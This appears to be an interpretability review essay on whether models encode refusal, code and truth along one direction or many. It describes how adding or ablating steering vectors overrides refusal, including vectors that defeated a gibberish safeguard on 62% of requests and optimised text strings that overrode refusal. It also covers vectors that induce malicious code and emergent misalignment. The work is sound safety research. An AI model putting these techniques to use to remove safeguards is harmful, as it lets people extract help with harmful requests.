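*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) measured Jacobians directly and summarised each by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the response. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Training seems to cause much of the narrowing, since in OLMo 3 7B the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. This fits the idea that later layers respond weakly to most directions. But the calculation processes each token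 alone, and a low effective rank doesn't mean the other directions have no effect, since a long enough vector can still matter there.

By contrast, *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) estimates that about 1,990 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions affect its output, measured at a middle layer over ordinary text. The estimate is very rough, with an interval from 545 to an impossible 5,130. It needn't contradict the Jacobian result, because a model could rely on a few directions for each input and different ones for different inputs. But then a vector whose extra length was harmless on the training prompt could easily do damage on another, whereas Goldman-Wetzler reports that his vectors also work on other prompts.

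The null-space argument also conflicts with the averaging results. If several vectors each equal v plus something in the null space, so does their plain average, which should therefore work as well as they do. Exact first-order equivalence therefore can't explain the code vectors, and neither can a single shared direction. The same bound applies to both explanations, because all the equivalent vectors share one effective part. For 800 of them to be orthogonal and equally long, each must be at least √800, or about 28, times as long as that part. This may help explain why the matched vectors are longer than the base vector, but not why their average fails.

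The failure makes more sense if the part of a steering vector that supposedly has no effect actually helps produce the behaviour. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split steering vectors for 100 concepts into a part pointing from the original activation towards an activation that expresses the concept, and a part orthogonal to it. When they shrank the orthogonal part, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, and the output stayed coherent for longer. If the code vectors behave similarly, averaging them removes something that helped produce code, even when it leaves the shared part intact.

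## Does a model really hold several directions for one concept?

Mack points out that the linear representation hypothesis can be true even if several directions correspond to the same human concept. Mack calls this feature multiplicity and distinguishes it from feature splitting, where a broad concept divides into narrower ones that a person can tell apart. Refusal, for example, might split into refusing to help with a crime and refusing to give medical advice. With pure multiplicity, a person could find no difference in meaning between the directions.

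The code vectors were designed to be imitations, so they are weak evidence that a model holds several directions for one concept. In the first post, Mack had found only two vectors that overrode refusal. In a follow-up, Mack looked for more with a method that finds hundreds of steering vectors at once.

### Deep causal transcoding

Let Δ(θ) be the change in a model's layer-20 activations when a vector θ is added at layer 10, averaged over prompts and token positions. Deep causal transcoding approximates this function with a small neural network that has one hidden layer:

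$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma(v_\ell\cdot\theta)\,u_\ell$$

Each of the m hidden units has an input direction $v_\ell$ at layer 10, an output direction $u_\ell$ at layer 20 and a strength $\alpha_\ell$. The unit takes θ's component along $v_\ell$, passes it through the function σ and moves the predicted activations along $u_\ell$ by the result. In the version that worked best, σ(x) = eˣ − 1, so a component of 0 has no effect, a component of 1 gives 1.7 and a component of 2 gives 6.4.

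The input directions then serve as steering vectors. As in MELBO, the training favours directions with large effects on later activations. It also makes the input directions orthogonal at the start of each round to keep them diverse, though they can overlap again by the end. The procedure doesn't reward two directions for having the same effect, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement among the code vectors.

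Mack fitted 512 directions in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, using eight harmful instructions as prompts. Each direction's score was the steered model's logit (its output before conversion to a probability) for "Sure" minus its logit for "Sorry". A score of 5 means "Sure" is about 150 times as likely as "Sorry", and 240 directions scored above that. Even the lowest-scoring of the 240 made the model comply in the examples Mack gives.

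The choice of prompts partly explains why there were so many vectors. The model would normally refuse all eight prompts, so making it comply is one of the biggest changes a vector could cause.

The 240 vectors had a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.36, compared with about 0.01 for random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions. Mack also reports a condition number of about 38. The condition number is 1 for orthogonal vectors of equal length and infinite if any vector is a linear combination of the others, so Mack takes 38 as a sign that the vectors don't lie in a much smaller subspace.

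This is weak evidence against a single underlying direction, because noisy copies of one direction would pass the same test. If every pair of the 240 vectors had a cosine of exactly 0.36, the condition number would be about 12, and each vector would have a cosine of √0.36 = 0.6 with their average. The 240 vectors could therefore share a large component, whereas 800 orthogonal vectors could not.

### Adding the directions and removing them

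Mack tested the noisy-copy idea by averaging the 240 vectors and rescaling the average to the strength of a single vector. The table compares the average with the individual vectors, first when added to the residual stream and then when used for directional ablation, which removes the activations' component along a vector's direction.

| | Score when added | Score when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Individual directions, mean | 7.85 | −2.39 |
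| Individual directions, best | 14.19 | 5.94 |
| Average of all 240 | 9.80 | 7.30 |

If each vector were the same true direction plus independent noise, averaging would cancel the noise, and the average should beat every individual vector. When added to the model's activations, the average beat the typical vector but fell well short of the best. Some of that gap may be luck, because the highest of 240 scores probably overstates how well that vector works.

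With ablation, by contrast, removing a single direction usually left "Sorry" ahead, and removing the average worked better than removing even the best individual direction. Mack also ablated the output directions at layer 20 and found the same pattern with lower scores.

Mack proposes that there is one primary direction and many secondary ones. The model normally uses the primary direction to process harmful requests, so removing it disrupts refusal. Adding a secondary direction can override refusal, but the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

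A calculation shows why ablating the average would work better than ablating one vector. Suppose refusal depends on the activation's component along a primary direction d, and one of the 240 vectors has a cosine of 0.6 with d. If the activation points along d, ablating that vector leaves 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the component, which may be enough for the model to refuse. The average lies closer to d, so ablating it leaves much less.

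A single direction is therefore enough to explain the ablation scores. The evidence for secondary directions comes from the addition scores, where the best individual vectors did better than the part they all share.

The hypothesis is also consistent with a well-known result that seems to contradict the idea of several directions for one concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They made supervised steering vectors from harmful and harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions, then picked the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Ablating this direction stopped the models refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because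 yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction they found as necessary and sufficient for refusal, but this doesn't rule out other directions that also change refusal when added. Their method selects one direction per model, so it couldn't have counted others. According to Mack, they found the primary direction.

Mack doesn't regard the question as settled. The score covers only the start of an answer, and the count of 240 depends on an arbitrary threshold of 5. Mack also hasn't ruled out feature splitting. The steered answers varied slightly from vector to vector, and Mack leaves open whether those variations mean anything.

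If there are many secondary directions, safety training that suppresses only the most prominent one would leave the others available. Mack tried the method on a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests. The best vector overrode this safeguard on 62% of test requests, compared with 6.2% for an earlier attack on the activations. The safeguard was incomplete, but we can't tell from this result whether the vector used a secondary direction or a primary one that the training had failed to suppress.

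### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test for refusal directions. Adding more of a direction must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They used gradient descent to train directions to meet these conditions.

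They then looked for whole regions in which every direction passes. Given orthogonal vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ of length 1, the region is the cone

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i\ :\ \lambda_i\ge 0\right\}$$

without the zero vector. With two basis vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). A list of orthogonal vectors that work individually is not enough, because every mixture with non-negative weights has to work too.

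Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and the weakest performed worse as the cones gained dimensions. This decline was smaller in the larger Qwen2.5 models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

Five orthogonal vectors could still all partly align with one shared direction, because the direction midway between them has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each. But ablating one of the five would leave about 80% of an activation's component along that shared direction. If refusal depended on that component alone, it would be surprising if each ablation worked on its own.

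Ablating a direction that the model never uses is also less likely to change its behaviour than adding that direction, because removing a component that isn't there does nothing, while adding a vector can push the activations somewhere new. The cones are therefore better evidence than the code vectors about how the model normally works.

### Orthogonal but not independent

Two orthogonal directions don't interfere at the layer where a researcher intervenes, but later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the one they got from average activations, then ablated each separately on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so the two could belong to the same mechanism.

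They proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and $\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu}$ the activation when direction μ is ablated throughout. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)},\lambda)=\cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\mu},\lambda)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(x^{(l)},\mu)=\cos(\tilde x^{(l)}_{\lambda},\mu)$$

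For example, if λ's cosine with the activation is 0.3 in a normal run but 0.1 after ablating μ, λ and μ are not independent. Wollschläger and colleagues penalised such changes during training and measured them at the last token of the prompt, so the directions they found are only approximately independent.

They searched for further directions one at a time, requiring each to be independent of the earlier ones. Several overrode refusal far more often than random directions did, though later ones succeeded less often. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the standard refusal direction. Ablating several standard directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal.

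They also tested whether text alone could affect one of these directions. They trained strings of text both to make the model comply and to weaken its representation of the direction. The strings overrode refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. So text can weaken the direction without direct edits to the activations. But because the training also rewarded compliance directly, the full 36% can't be attributed to this one direction.

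Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had produced by intervening on the standard refusal direction. They acknowledge this limitation, which may have made the new directions more alike than they would otherwise be.

### How many directions there are depends on the test

The counts so far come from different models and behaviours, so they aren't directly comparable, but the largest counts come from tests that only add vectors.

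| What the directions had to do | Number found |
|---|---|
| Produce code when added, while orthogonal to one another | More than 800 |
| Score above 5 for overriding refusal when added | 240 of 512 |
| Control refusal when added and when ablated, as must every mixture of them | Cones of up to 5 dimensions |
| Override refusal when ablated, without affecting one another | Several, with declining success |
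| Control refusal better than the other candidates | 1, by design |

Another possible test is whether a direction predicts refusal. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) examined how safety training changes a model's activations and found that one dominant direction predicts refusal, and so do several directions orthogonal to it. This supports the idea that refusal occupies a subspace, but a direction can predict refusal without helping to cause it.

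### Different directions for different refusals

Some of the directions found for refusal differ because they represent different kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 directions from different kinds of request that a model should decline, including crimes, questions with missing information and tasks beyond its abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to orthogonal.

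Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B made it refuse 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. At that strength, differences between the directions would be hard to see because the model refuses almost everything, although Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. In Qwen-7B-Chat, however, the direction for incomplete requests left refusal rates at about 50%, the same as without steering.

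The ablation results closely resemble Mack's. In Gemma, ablating single directions removed between 0 and 14% of refusals to harmful requests, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81%. In Llama 3 8B, the single directions removed 14–39% and the mixed one 70%. But Joad and colleagues report that ablating the main safety direction makes refusals of safety-related requests collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test in Gemma, where ablating that direction removed only 1.8% of refusals.

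The 11 directions mostly changed how the model refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led to refusals emphasizing that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests led to refusals expressing confusion. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and many others specific to one or a few. These differences are easy to interpret, so this is feature splitting around a shared core.

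Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. One direction separates harmful requests from ordinary questions, and the other separates questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says, from ordinary questions. The cosine similarity between these two directions is 0.25. Their cosine similarities with a direction computed by the method of Arditi and colleagues are 0.68 and 0.24, respectively.

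The single refusal direction may therefore be a mixture, but the second component is a small part of it. Their cosine is 0.24, so only about 6% of that component's squared length lies along the single direction. The angles are also imprecise, because Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to ten prompts per category in 3,584 dimensions, where many different directions would separate the prompts perfectly.

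The interventions are more convincing. Removing 250 autoencoder features associated with harmful requests cut the refusal rate for those requests from 100% to 55%, while the rate for questions about the model stayed at 100%. Removing 250 features associated with questions about the model cut the refusal rate for those questions from 100% to 35%, while the rate for harmful requests was still 95%. However, a closer reading of the outputs showed that most of the second drop came from the model giving vaguer evasions instead of formal refusals, so it rarely revealed more.

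Khindkar and Povarova also added the average-difference direction for harmful requests while the model answered questions about itself. The model still usually refused, but its use of words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same length, the rate was at most 2.2. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect.

### Other behaviours

Most of this work concerns refusal, but other behaviours show similar results. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* describes four vectors for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each trained on a single example to produce a different kind of malicious code. All four also made the model give more harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, which is far above chance but well below the values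 near 1 expected if all four were the same direction.

The author didn't train any of the vectors to copy another, but paired each with the same second vector, which suppressed refusal and had much less effect alone. Strengthening one vector also replaced generally harmful answers with talk of hacking. The vectors may therefore combine a shared tendency towards harm with something specific to each kind of code.

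*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector trained on one set of questions also worked on a second set, even though it wasn't aligned with the vector trained on that second set. This is weak evidence that the model holds several directions for one concept, because the first vector came from layer 3 and the second from a later layer, and the same direction may mean different things at different layers.

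*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) applied the cone method to simple true and false statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. Ablating directions from a five-dimensional cone changed 100% of correct answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 97% in Gemma 2 9B, but only 27% in Gemma 2 2B. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" was always correct for a true statement. A direction that simply controls the tendency to say "Yes" would pass this test, so the cones may have little to do with truth.

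In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to separate truth from falsehood on several domains together, including definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. They removed the direction it used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions, all orthogonal to one another, each separated truth from falsehood well across the domains. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked in one domain but barely beat chance elsewhere.

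The general directions were better for detecting truth than for steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a general direction lowered the odds of a correct answer relative to an incorrect one by about 7%. Most of the domain-specific directions raised those odds, and the average across all domain-specific directions was an increase of about 5%. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions trained on facts. Still, a model can hold several orthogonal directions that can be used to detect a concept, even if not all of them are useful for controlling it.

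Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether two classifiers detect the same thing. They used a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each direction. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated across two axes, with variance 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but their weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, so as classifiers they would produce nearly the same outputs.

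Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a classifier trained on one dataset worked on the other, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. So orthogonal directions can be almost interchangeable for detecting a concept. For steering, the right weights would depend on how strongly each direction affects later layers, which the variance of the activations doesn't measure.
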